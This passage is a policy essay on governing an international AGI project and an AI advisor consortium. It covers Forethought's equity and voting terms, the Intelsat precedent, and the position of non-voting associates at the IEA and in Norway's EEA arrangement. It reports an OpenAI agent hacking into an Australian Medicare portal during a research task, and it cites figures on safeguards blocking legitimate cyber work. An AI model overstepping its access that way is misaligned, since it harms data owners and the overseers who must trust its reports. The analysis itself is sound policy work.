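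Ghana and China would see this bargain very differently. Ghana has no prospect of training a model of that size soon, so it would receive money and access for giving up something it could not do anyway. China would have to stop its frontier programmes for nearly the same package. Forethought particularly wants the rewards to discourage states that could steal a model, or compete by neglecting safety, from doing so. But the rewards depend on population and statehood, not on how much a state gives up.

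States are better protected against losing good standing than at many of the bodies described so far. Whether a state is in good standing counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. But the draft does not specify whether states keep the status until such a majority removes it or need that majority to obtain it. The United States could not cut off a country by itself under the first rule, but under the second it could keep a country out by not agreeing.

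The computing limit is less secure. The treaty lets the project change the limit over time and does not list such a change among the major decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could lower the limit alone, and a state that had obeyed the old limit might then need permission for its own modest models.

The promise on sovereignty would be hard to enforce. Forethought proposes several checks on the United States, including switches that would let the leaders of every founding state shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the founders would also each hold part of an encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Outsiders would have none of these controls, so they would have to trust that some founder would act on their behalf, even if doing so considerably harmed its own interests.

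Forethought still has a serious reason to make the promise. In a companion note, summarised in its introduction to the series, it argues that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government, and that non-participants would then need major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty. If the technology develops that way, the danger is real, and a promise with no means of enforcement seems weak protection against it.

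### Ten per cent of the equity

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States receives 52% of the equity and the other eight founders share 15%. Four of those founders (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) already share intelligence with the United States, and the other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) matter to the supply of chips. Other investors can buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% is for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population.

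Forethought does not work out what each country would get. If the nine founders take nothing from the 10% and every other member of the United Nations is in good standing, 184 states with about 7.5 billion people share it. Each state gets 5% divided by 184, or 0.027%, from the half that is split equally. India has about 1.47 billion people, or 19.6% of the total, so it gets another 0.98% from the half split by population and just over 1% altogether. Ghana, with about 35 million people, gets 0.023% for its population and about 0.05% altogether.

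If China refused the conditions, the others would divide its share. The word "all" in the treaty might also mean that the founders draw on the 10%, which would reduce everyone else's share. The table gives the results with rounded population figures.

| States that share the 10% | India | China | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the founders | 1.01% | 0.97% | 0.051% |
| All except the founders and China | 1.23% | None | 0.056% |
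| All, including the founders | 0.91% | 0.88% | 0.047% |
| All, including the founders, but not China | 1.09% | None | 0.051% |

China's absence would raise India's share by about a fifth and Ghana's by about a tenth. The change matters more for India, because a country needs more than 1% of the investment in the project to have a seat on its board of governors. India is so close to 1% when China is in good standing that a small change in the population figures could decide whether it gets a seat. It would be above 1% either way if China were absent, so it would have a mild interest in China refusing to take part.

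All this assumes that free equity counts towards the 1%, which the text leaves open. The founders are supposed to invest in proportion to their equity, but a state in good standing receives its shares in return for its restraint. If only money counts, India has no seat because it has invested nothing, however much equity it is given.

It could buy one. Forethought expects a single leading training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If that were the total investment, India would have to put in a little over $10 billion, hundreds of times what it pays CERN in a year. Ghana would need to buy about 0.95% even if its grant counted. Small states might do better together, since the plan lets an "economic area" join as a single member. Africa's 54 states would receive about 2.5% between them, which would put them well over the threshold if the project allowed them to pool their grants.

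The money could still be worth having. If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year and paid it all out, India would receive about $1 billion, or roughly 70 cents a person. Ghana would get $50 million, or about $1.40 a person. A state with 10,000 inhabitants would get around $2,700 a person, because half the money is split equally among states. These sums would grow with the profits, and an AI that could do most human work more cheaply than people might earn far more than $100 billion. A government that had lost much of its income tax revenue to automation would need the payments to be much larger.

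### What a vote is worth

Members vote in proportion to their equity, so the United States, with 52%, would decide every ordinary question even if all the other members voted against it. The list of major decisions does not include the price of access for outsiders, so the United States could apparently set it alone.

Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to publish it and what limits to place on the values the project trains into it. They need two-thirds of the votes, and the main text of the note also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States holds 52% of the votes, so it can block a major decision but cannot pass one alone.

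The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need, so they can outvote everyone else if they agree. All the other investors and states in good standing together hold 33%, just short of the third needed to block a decision. They could block one if a single founder joined them.

This gives outsiders' votes some value when the founders disagree. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, each would have about 1.9%. If one of them opposed a proposal, the other founders would have 65.1% and would need about 1.5 percentage points from outsiders. India's free equity would not be enough by itself, but India's and China's together would be. The Americans would then have a reason to bargain with those two countries, or with any country that had bought a larger stake, though they would have no such reason on an ordinary question.

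Even this small influence depends on which shares carry votes and which count toward the total. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the free 10% may carry no vote. Companies can buy part of the 23%, but those shares never carry a vote. If the project leaves non-voting shares out of the total, the United States' proportion rises.

| Shares that count | United States | All founders | What the United States still needs for two-thirds |
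|---|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52.0% | 67.0% | 14.7% of the equity |
| All except the free 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 8% of the equity |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | 100% | Nothing |

The third row would apply if companies bought everything on sale, and it might also apply on the first day, before the project had sold any of it. The United States would then hold two-thirds of the votes. The main text would still require five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition, so under the draft Washington could decide everything alone. This is probably an oversight, because Forethought wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. Negotiators would need to fix it, but a state outside the founding group would not be part of the negotiations and could not ask them to.

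### Intelsat and its second agreement

Forethought took its voting system from Intelsat, which the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own a global satellite system (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Members invested money and paid for the satellite service they used. They received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

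The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, because votes were based on the use of international telephone lines. New members could never hold more than 17% between them, which kept the American share above half. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including the budget and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days.

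In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that weighted votes can leave one state in charge and still give its allies real influence. That seems right for the allies, but the United States had kept developing countries out of the founding talks, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

The 1964 agreement was temporary. It required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, which had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union and let all parties help determine policy. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used, so the United States lost its majority and had to find partners among the other members. Comsat, the American company that had managed Intelsat, had to hand over that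 role by 1979.

This is encouraging for a state that accepts poor terms to join early. But everyone in 1964 expected America's technological lead to shrink, so the other states could wait for better terms. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance in AI grows instead. A country that had automated its research might need its partners less each year.

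Forethought's treaty is also temporary. The parties must make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. But the treaty does not repeat Intelsat's guarantees about who may take part or what the new terms must respect. States in good standing are not parties to the treaty, so they would have no obvious right to attend the talks on permanent arrangements.

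Poor countries could also offer Intelsat more than they could offer an AI project. The United States needed them, or companies working on their soil, to build ground stations, and it needed their support in the international body that allocated radio frequencies, where each country had one vote. It also wanted to win them over from the Soviet Union. An AI project needs chips, talent and electricity, which come mostly from richer countries, though competition with China might again give the United States a reason to court poorer ones.

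Intelsat protected its poorer customers by banning price discrimination. When competition forced it to charge less in rich countries, it had to charge less in poor ones too. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, prices in poor countries would otherwise have been much higher. An AI advisor consortium could adopt the same rule for its answers, though its rich members might eventually stop supporting the rule. By the end of the twentieth century, developed countries no longer supported Intelsat in its old form, and it became a private company in 2001.

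### The argument from feasibility

Forethought calls the founding group in its proposal "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. The United States already dominates AI, so the most likely alternative is a project under complete US control. A plan that gives eight other governments a say in major decisions and everyone else some money is an improvement on that.

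The distribution of computing power supports this. According to figures that Abecassis and colleagues cite, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in October 2025, and the other six G7 members together had about 7% as much as the United States. An American government might therefore consider it generous to accept only 52% of the votes.

Abecassis and colleagues would dispute that the alternative is total American control. They think bridge powers can compete with less money if they pool their resources and choose their research well, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as firms that came close to the leaders at lower cost. Several of Forethought's eight smaller founders could belong to such a partnership. If the partnership is feasible, those states should not accept an American majority just because it is better than total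 American control. Forethought lists the threat of a rival project among the ways they could pressure Washington. That threat would be more convincing if the bridge powers had already begun to invest together.

For states outside both groups, the argument from feasibility is weaker in a different way. It explains why the United States would insist on controlling the project, but not why the offer to outsiders has to be so loosely worded. The founders could count free equity towards a board seat, make the price of access a major decision, and guarantee outsiders a place in the talks on permanent terms. The United States would still keep its majority on ordinary questions and its veto on major ones.

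The treatment of Taiwan is harder to defend on these grounds. Taiwan makes many of the advanced chips the project would need, yet Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for building chip factories. Its chips should give it at least as much leverage as American magnets give the United States at CERN, but its dispute with China would put it at a disadvantage before negotiations began.

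## What an associate seat would give at an AI advisor

Forethought's draft treaty would let non-members in good standing buy restricted access to a project's models, but it leaves most of the practical terms open. An associate of an AI advisor consortium would want those terms in writing. The table applies the six tests to an advisor and shows how far a non-voting seat could meet each need.

| Test | What a non-member would need | What a seat without a vote provides | What else it would take |
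|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Prompt notice of new capabilities and incidents | Papers for the meetings it may attend | A contract with a deadline and a named contact |
| Right to speak | A say on which questions the advisor refuses | A hearing, except in closed sessions | A contract listing the subjects it may ask about |
| Agenda influence | Knowledge of what members ask about it, so that it can object | Almost nothing | A right to inspect the records of questions |
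| Posts and contracts | Trained staff inside the organisation | Eligibility for some posts, if the rules copy CERN's | A secondment agreement |
| Output access | Its own quota of questions | Nothing by itself | A contract, and a way to check the answers |
| Security against withdrawal | A guarantee that access will continue | Early warning at best | A long notice period, and a reserve system that it controls |

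### Notice of incidents

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer) was researching medical spending when it hacked into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

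OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national AI safety institute heard nine days after the email arrived, which was 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more passed before it emailed Services Australia, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government.

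Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and told reporters that the company had written to "just the public mailbox". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the email. If so, the government did not get formal notice even through a meeting with the head of the company.

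Companies can currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This commits the government only to considering a duty, although it plans AI legislation for 2027.

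An AI advisor only answers questions, so it could not break into a portal by itself. Its owners might still discover that someone had stolen a ministry's questions, or that the advisor could explain how to make a new weapon, and an associate would want to know before the next council meeting. The associate could not easily use its own law to force the owners to tell it, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Its association agreement would need to set a deadline for telling it, perhaps 72 hours, and name a responsible office on each side. The nine days lost within the Australian government are a good reason to choose the receiving office carefully.

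### Who could test the restricted models

Some governments also learned far more than others about the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it believed could make large cyber attacks more likely, to selected companies and organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and had already acted on the results. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned how the model worked in talks with Anthropic but could not test it. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed any talks.

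The BSI was in roughly an observer's position. It could ask questions and hear the replies, but it had to take them on trust. Britain had no formal status at Anthropic either, but it had a state institute whose staff knew how to test such models, which is probably one reason Anthropic gave it access.

Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Project Glasswing, the programme for Mythos Preview. The programme had about 200 participants, including the US government. After the American order of 12 June, Anthropic told ENISA that it would not get access. Cisco and Dragos, two companies already in the programme, kept their access. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, which relays a report by Bloomberg, adds that it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could stay.

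The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in response to the order that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also took the order as further evidence that Europe needed its own technology. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that the "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the advanced sciences.

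Australia had been calmer about its own access. In May its government advised agencies to fix basic security weaknesses and told them they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected (quoted in iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). This is sensible advice for defending a network, because much of that work is repairing old software. It would be less reassuring to a government if all its trading partners could consult an AI advisor and it could not.

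By October, governments could apply to Anthropic as customers through a three-tier programme. Government security teams are eligible for the two lower tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The top tier has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for that tier, so a European grid operator would probably have to satisfy both.

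The US government was also involved early with OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. Altman said that the model had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding software flaws, to a small group of approved customers, who must normally send their requests from approved networks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) names no government among those customers.

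### Refusals, questions and quotas

An associate would want the advisor to answer its own legitimate questions and to refuse members' questions when the answers could harm it. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding.

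An associate's health ministry might find that a filter against biological weapons also blocked its questions about vaccines. The associate's delegate could probably get this corrected by explaining the problem, because the members would lose nothing. The delegate would have less success against a filter that benefits the members, such as one that stops associates from asking about members' trade strategies. The associate would need its agreement to list subjects like that, and the council should be able to change the list only with the associate's consent.

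The associate could object to harmful questions only if it knew that members were asking them. Members would strongly resist telling it, because their questions would reveal their plans. The associate would also find it hard to insist, because it would want its own questions kept secret. Both sides might accept an independent inspector who could search the records and report only whether a member had broken an agreed limit. This would require the system to record every question automatically, in a form that members could not edit.

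A planned commercial arrangement offers a partial model for protecting an associate's questions. Anthropic retains customers' data to look for misuse, but Help Net Security reports that the company plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. An associate could ask to keep its records at home on similar terms.

An associate state would also want some of its own people inside the organisation, because they might notice when a filter or a model changed. India's experience at ITER suggests that a secondment agreement would be a more reliable way to get them in than eligibility for posts. Members would worry that seconded engineers might take secrets home, so they would probably offer places in the teams that test answers and handle users' complaints, away from the model itself.

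The quota would be harder to dilute if it were set as a share of computing time, say 2%, rather than as a number of questions a month, because one question might take a second of computing and another a week. The agreement should also settle who goes first when everyone asks at once. Otherwise, in the opening week of an epidemic, members could jump the queue, and the associate might receive its full annual quota but get the most urgent answers a month late.

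### How far a contract protects access

After the June order, which Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey, European researchers disagreed about how to protect their access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build models to compete with Mythos. The Decoder reports that he wanted access contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models, because American ones could be switched off at any time.

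A contract binds the supplier, but as IO+ points out, it gives little protection against a national security order from the supplier's government. Röttger's trade threats are one answer, but they would work better for the EU than for a small country. An associate of a consortium would be in a better position than Anthropic's customers, because it could make its agreement with both the organisation and the host state, and require a year's notice. The host could still break its promise, and most associates could do little to punish it.

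Only a system on the associate's own territory would keep working after that. Members unwilling to hand over the advisor itself might still license an older, weaker version as a reserve. A health service could keep using it for routine diagnoses, but it would be much less useful in a negotiation with a member that had the newest version.

In 2026, existing users' access seems to have been more secure than newcomers'. Cisco and Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview when ENISA lost its invitation, and in October Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into its top tier without a new review for the models they already used. These are only a few cases, and they concern a company's customers, but they suggest an associate should start using the advisor as soon as it can instead of relying on a promise of later access.

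### One proposal, from the papers to the decision

Suppose a consortium has nine full members and rules like CERN's. Chile is an associate and is negotiating a long-term lithium contract with one of the members. The council will meet on 22 June to consider a proposal to let members ask the advisor about other states' negotiating positions.

Chile's delegate may already have heard about the idea in a committee that associates can attend. If the President puts it into a restricted session, the delegate receives the agenda by 1 June and normally the paper by 8 June. The foreign ministry in Santiago then has two weeks to study it. Officials there notice that "other states" includes associates. A member could ask the advisor for the lowest price Chile would accept, and the advisor could estimate it from public budgets, past contracts and ministers' speeches.

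Chile would like an exemption for associates, but its delegate can neither propose one nor vote on it. A full member has to submit the amendment in writing by 20 June, and another has to second it. The most promising sponsors are members that have their own reasons to worry, since "other states" also includes fellow members. For example, a small member about to negotiate fishing rights with a larger one might be willing to sponsor a text that protects both members and associates. Chile could shape the rule through such a sponsor.

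On 22 June Chile's delegate may ask to speak, and might warn that Chile will stop sharing geological data if the proposal passes. Chile cannot move to postpone the proposal. The members then decide, and five of their nine votes are enough to approve it. If the council required consensus, a single sympathetic member could block it.

A closed session would remove almost all of these opportunities. A proposal to study other governments' positions could easily fall under a rule like CERN's on confidential papers. If the President put the item into a closed session and didn't invite Chile's delegate, the delegate would miss the paper on 8 June, the debate on 22 June and the minutes afterwards. The President might instead split the item, putting the general rule in restricted session and the list of target countries in closed session. Chile's delegate would then take part in the debate on the general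 rule without learning that Chile was on the list.

An observer such as Morocco could attend an item in restricted session only if the council agreed, so the governments that wanted to ask about Morocco would decide whether it heard the debate. The council would be unlikely to discuss this subject in open session. If the members admitted Morocco, its delegate would get the paper and could ask to speak, much like Chile's. Otherwise Morocco would have to rely on a friendly delegation or a leak.

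| Step | Associate, restricted session | Observer, restricted session | Either of them, closed session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, by 8 June | Yes | Only if the council admits it | No |
| Amendment, by 20 June | Only through two members | Only through two members | Only through two members, without seeing the paper |
| Debate, 22 June | May ask to speak | Only if the council admits it | Shut out unless the President invites it |
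| Vote, 22 June | No | No | No |
| Minutes | Yes | Only if the council admits it | No |

Even in a restricted session, Chile would learn only about the rule. Once the rule was in force, the delegate would have no way of knowing whether a member had asked about lithium.

### Answers that lose value when shared

Suppose Chile would accept as little as $10,000 a tonne for its lithium, and the member would pay up to $16,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle, at $13,000. If the member learns Chile's limit from the advisor, it can offer $10,500 and refuse to move. It then saves $2,500 a tonne, all at Chile's expense. If Chile can also ask the advisor for the member's limit, the price will probably return towards the middle, and the member will gain very little from knowing Chile's.

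The members would therefore have a reason to withhold the answers an associate most needed. They would have much less reason to withhold medical advice, because a malaria treatment works just as well in one country when others have it too. An associate's quota might be generous in medicine but nearly worthless in diplomacy. Chile would benefit more from a right to ask about any subject open to members than from a larger number of questions.

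CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, by Anthropic's own count. When a company repairs its software, all its customers benefit, including those in countries without access to Anthropic's model. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw could use it in an attack. An associate that received members' answers a month late might still get most of the medical benefit, but for that month it would be exposed to software flaws that members already knew about.

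### Checking for a weaker version

An associate's right to ask the same questions as a member is worth little if the answers are worse. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show how much a model's usefulness can depend on who is asking. The company gave it ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set for three levels of access. Help Net Security reports the results.

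| Level of access | Trials blocked, out of 50 | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General | 50 | 0 |
| Defense, the lowest special tier | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team, the middle tier | 0 | 34 |

Anthropic had a good reason for these differences, and its customers can see when the model refuses. A consortium could treat associates less openly by giving their questions less computing time or older data, or by instructing the advisor to leave out the best option. The associate would then receive a plausible answer and have no refusal to complain about. If the advisor was better than human experts, the associate's own experts might not notice what was missing.

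A friendly member could help an associate compare the two versions by putting the same questions to its own. The test would need many questions because some differences would arise by chance. If the members' version answered 90% correctly and the associates' version 80%, about 200 questions to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the associates' version scored 88%, the test would need about 3,800 questions to each, which is almost four months' quota for an associate allowed a thousand a month.

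The test would also need questions whose answers can be checked, such as mathematical problems or forecasts that come true or fail within a few weeks. But the consortium might recognise such questions as a test and answer them properly, while weakening its advice on trade or defence. A good result would make it unlikely that the associate was getting worse answers in general, but it could still be getting worse answers on the subjects that mattered most.

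An inspector in the data centre could look for differences in how the advisor treats members and associates by comparing the models, instructions and computing limits applied to each group. Secure hardware could add a signed record of the software that produced each answer, though the associate would have to trust the hardware's maker. The consortium could also send every question through a common gateway that removed the user's name, to help stop the advisor from telling members from associates, but the wording of the questions would still reveal who some users were. For example, a question about how Chile should respond to a lithium offer would almost certainly come from Chile.

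## Would voice without a vote satisfy excluded states?

In the lithium example, Chile could object to a rule that harmed it but could not block the rule. Some governments might still value being heard, while others might resent being asked for an opinion that changed nothing. Psychologists have studied how individuals react in this position, and the experience of India and Norway gives some evidence of how states react.

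### Experiments on being heard

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published one of the best-known experiments as *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set a target. One group gave its opinion before the experimenter decided. Another could comment only after hearing the decision, when it was too late to change the target. The rest could not comment at all.

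Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as the fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still higher than those who had no say. People therefore seem to want a hearing partly because it may change the result and partly because being heard makes them feel respected. By this reasoning, a consortium would gain some goodwill by consulting associates after a decision, but considerably more by doing so beforehand.

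In 1979, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues ran experiments on people who received unfairly low pay. Participants who could give their opinion were generally more satisfied than those who could not. But when participants learned that someone else also considered the pay unfair, those who had given their opinion became less satisfied than those who could not. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. It could easily occur in an AI advisor consortium with twenty associates, because associates that lost the same argument would discuss it with one another.

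Later reviews also treat the benefit of voice as conditional. *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) examined conflicting results on whether voice makes people consider a procedure fair. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) argued that the effects of procedure and outcome cannot be studied separately. Its review of 45 samples found that fair treatment mattered most to people who received unfavourable decisions. People may therefore find such a decision easier to accept after a sincere hearing, but harder if the hearing looks like a pretence.

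Even a sincere hearing does not make up for a poor result. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw found in 1985 that the fairness of outcomes explained almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with those outcomes as the fairness of the procedure did. Procedure had more influence on what people thought of the institution or its leaders. An associate might therefore respect how the consortium's council works and still be angry about its own quota.

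### Surveys about international bodies

Survey experiments come closer to world politics. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an international body and compare how legitimate each group considers it. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, reports experiments of this kind in four countries, covering seven organisations. Respondents cared about how an organisation made its decisions as well as how well it performed.

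Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer studied participation more directly in 2013, with survey experiments on global environmental policy. They found that involving civil society groups made policymaking more legitimate in the public's eyes. Such groups rarely have a vote in international negotiations, so the result suggests that participation without a vote can improve an organisation's reputation. It doesn't show that the groups themselves were satisfied, or that a government would be.

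These findings may not apply to states. A large country may be able to leave and set up a rival consortium, an option that students in an experiment don't have. Governments can also check over many years whether their speeches ever changed a decision. Their opposition parties will point out the missing vote, and governments may exaggerate their dissatisfaction to get better terms. Survey respondents judge only a short description and don't live with the consequences of exclusion.

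Still, diplomats may react to exclusion as other people do, and governments answer to citizens who may take it as an insult. The experiments make it plausible that courtesy and early consultation would help. They cannot show whether that would be enough for a state with a great deal to lose, so the behaviour of governments is better evidence.

### India at the International Energy Agency

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers had cut off supplies to some of them. Its members hold emergency oil stocks and can release them together. The agency also publishes energy data and forecasts that many governments use, and it now works on renewable energy and critical minerals as well as oil.

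In 2015 the International Energy Agency (IEA) created association, a lower status for non-member countries. China, Indonesia and Thailand were the first to take it. The joint declaration (IEA, 2015) calls association "non-binding" and lists the technical groups that associates may attend. The list includes the groups on oil emergencies and the oil market, but not the budget committee or the Governing Board, which makes the decisions. Associates also get priority for training and for secondments to the agency's staff.

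| | Full member | Association country |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Board | A seat and a weighted vote | No seat, but invitations to ministers' meetings |
| Technical groups | Takes part | May attend those on the list |
| Emergency oil stocks | Must hold them | States an intention to build and maintain them |
| Joint release of oil | Shares in a unanimous decision | No vote and no duty to contribute |
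| Common expenses | Pays a share | No share under the founding agreement |

India became an associate of the International Energy Agency (IEA) in March 2017, signed a strategic partnership in January 2021 and applied for full membership in October 2023, according to Energy Monitor (2024). The Indian Express' *India seeks to join IEA* explains that India wanted a role in decisions at an agency with growing influence over energy policy, so attending technical meetings for more than six years had evidently not satisfied it.

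India had no vote when the IEA responded to an oil emergency in March 2026. War between the United States, Israel and Iran had almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history. India's oil ministry welcomed the decision and offered to support it, according to Republic World's *India Welcomes IEA's Historic Release of 400 Million Barrels Emergency Oil Stocks* (2026).

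India still benefited, because oil trades on a world market and a release that lowers the price helps every importer, including those that contribute nothing. India had no duty to release its own stocks, and although it could not influence when the members acted or how much they released, it probably wanted much the same thing as they did. An associate of an AI advisor consortium could not count on shared benefits or shared interests, because the members could keep the advisor's answers to themselves and might use them against it.

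The main obstacle to India's application is Article 71 of the founding agreement (English text at Likumi.lv), which opens accession to members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The Governing Board can admit an OECD country by majority. India does not belong to the OECD and, according to The Indian Express, has no inclination to join it. To admit India, the members would have to make an exception or amend the agreement, and Article 73 requires unanimity for any amendment. A single government could block India's application, though it might be outvoted on an OECD country's.

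Oil stocks are another obstacle. Members must hold enough to cover 90 days, according to *India to Join International Energy Agency (IEA)*, published by IAS Gyan, a site for people preparing for India's civil service examinations. Reports of India's stocks vary widely because they count different things. Business Today's *India mulls national reserve policy to raise crude storage capacity* (2026) gives 74 days, apparently including what state-run oil companies hold, and reports a plan to reach 100 to 150 days. Kiran NN (2026), in *India's Strategic Oil Reserves Cover Just 10 Days Of Imports*, counts only the strategic reserve.

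Under the agreement's annex, members subtract 10% from their total stocks, because some oil at the bottom of a tank or in daily use is never really available. If the IEA still counts this way and the 74 days use its definitions, India has about 67 days and falls 23 short. It would need total stocks of 100 days to be credited with the required 90. India looks able to meet this condition within a few years, though doing so would be expensive. The membership fee would matter much less, since the agency's whole operational budget was €77.9 million in 2024, according to the IEA's *Structure*.

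The talks have moved slowly since the members agreed to open them in February 2024 (IEA, 2024). Two years later, the agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, told a press conference that India's membership was "in its final stages" (Hindustan Times, *India’s full membership in final stages*). The official summary of that week's ministerial meeting is more cautious and welcomes only "recent developments" in the discussions (IEA, 2026).

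Brazil, an associate since 2017, is now further along than India. It asked for membership in September 2025, almost two years after India did, and in February 2026 the members unanimously agreed to start its formal accession process (IEA (2026)). Brazil is not in the OECD either, but it has been negotiating to join since 2022 and so may eventually satisfy the existing rule, whereas India is asking the members to change it.

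In March 2026, a month after Birol's remark, India's oil ministry still described the country as an associate member. India has kept that status while it pursues its application, so it evidently values association but does not consider it a substitute for a vote.

### Norway and the rules of the single market

Norway has been without a vote for much longer. Its voters rejected membership of the European Union in 1972 and again in 1994, the second time by 52.2% to 47.8%. Since January 1994 it has belonged to the European Economic Area (EEA), which lets it take part in the EU's single market and requires it to adopt the market's rules. The agreement does not cover the EU's common policies on farming and fisheries.

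Norwegian experts can contribute while the European Commission is preparing a proposal, but Norway has no vote when EU governments and the European Parliament adopt it. Norway can formally refuse to accept a new rule. The EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement, so Norwegian companies could lose some of their market access. Norway also pays for projects in the EU's poorer member states.

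An official committee under the law professor Fredrik Sejersted reviewed Norway's agreements with the EU in *Outside and Inside* (2012). It estimated that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of the EU legislation that applied to full participants. The committee judged that the agreements had served Norway's interests well, especially economically. But it saw a serious democratic problem, because Norway was bound in practice by rules it had no vote on. It also found that European questions got little attention in Norwegian politics, which made it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible.

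A second committee, led by the researcher Line Eldring, reported in April 2024. It again concluded that the EEA had served Norway well, and it did not find that the looser agreements of countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom would give Norwegian businesses equally good access. EU policy had spread into areas such as health preparedness, industry and security, where it was less clear what the EEA covered. The committee wanted Norway to engage earlier in EU decisions and adopt new rules faster.

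Two reviews twelve years apart found the same bargain tolerable even though Norway had no vote. This is good evidence that a government can accept many rules made by others if the benefits are large and reliable. It is weaker evidence about excluded states, because Norway's voters chose to stay out of the EU and the country could apply again. The EEA is also a compromise between Norwegians who wanted to join the EU and those who wanted little to do with it. A state that a consortium had refused would have no such reasons to be content.

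### When a state would accept

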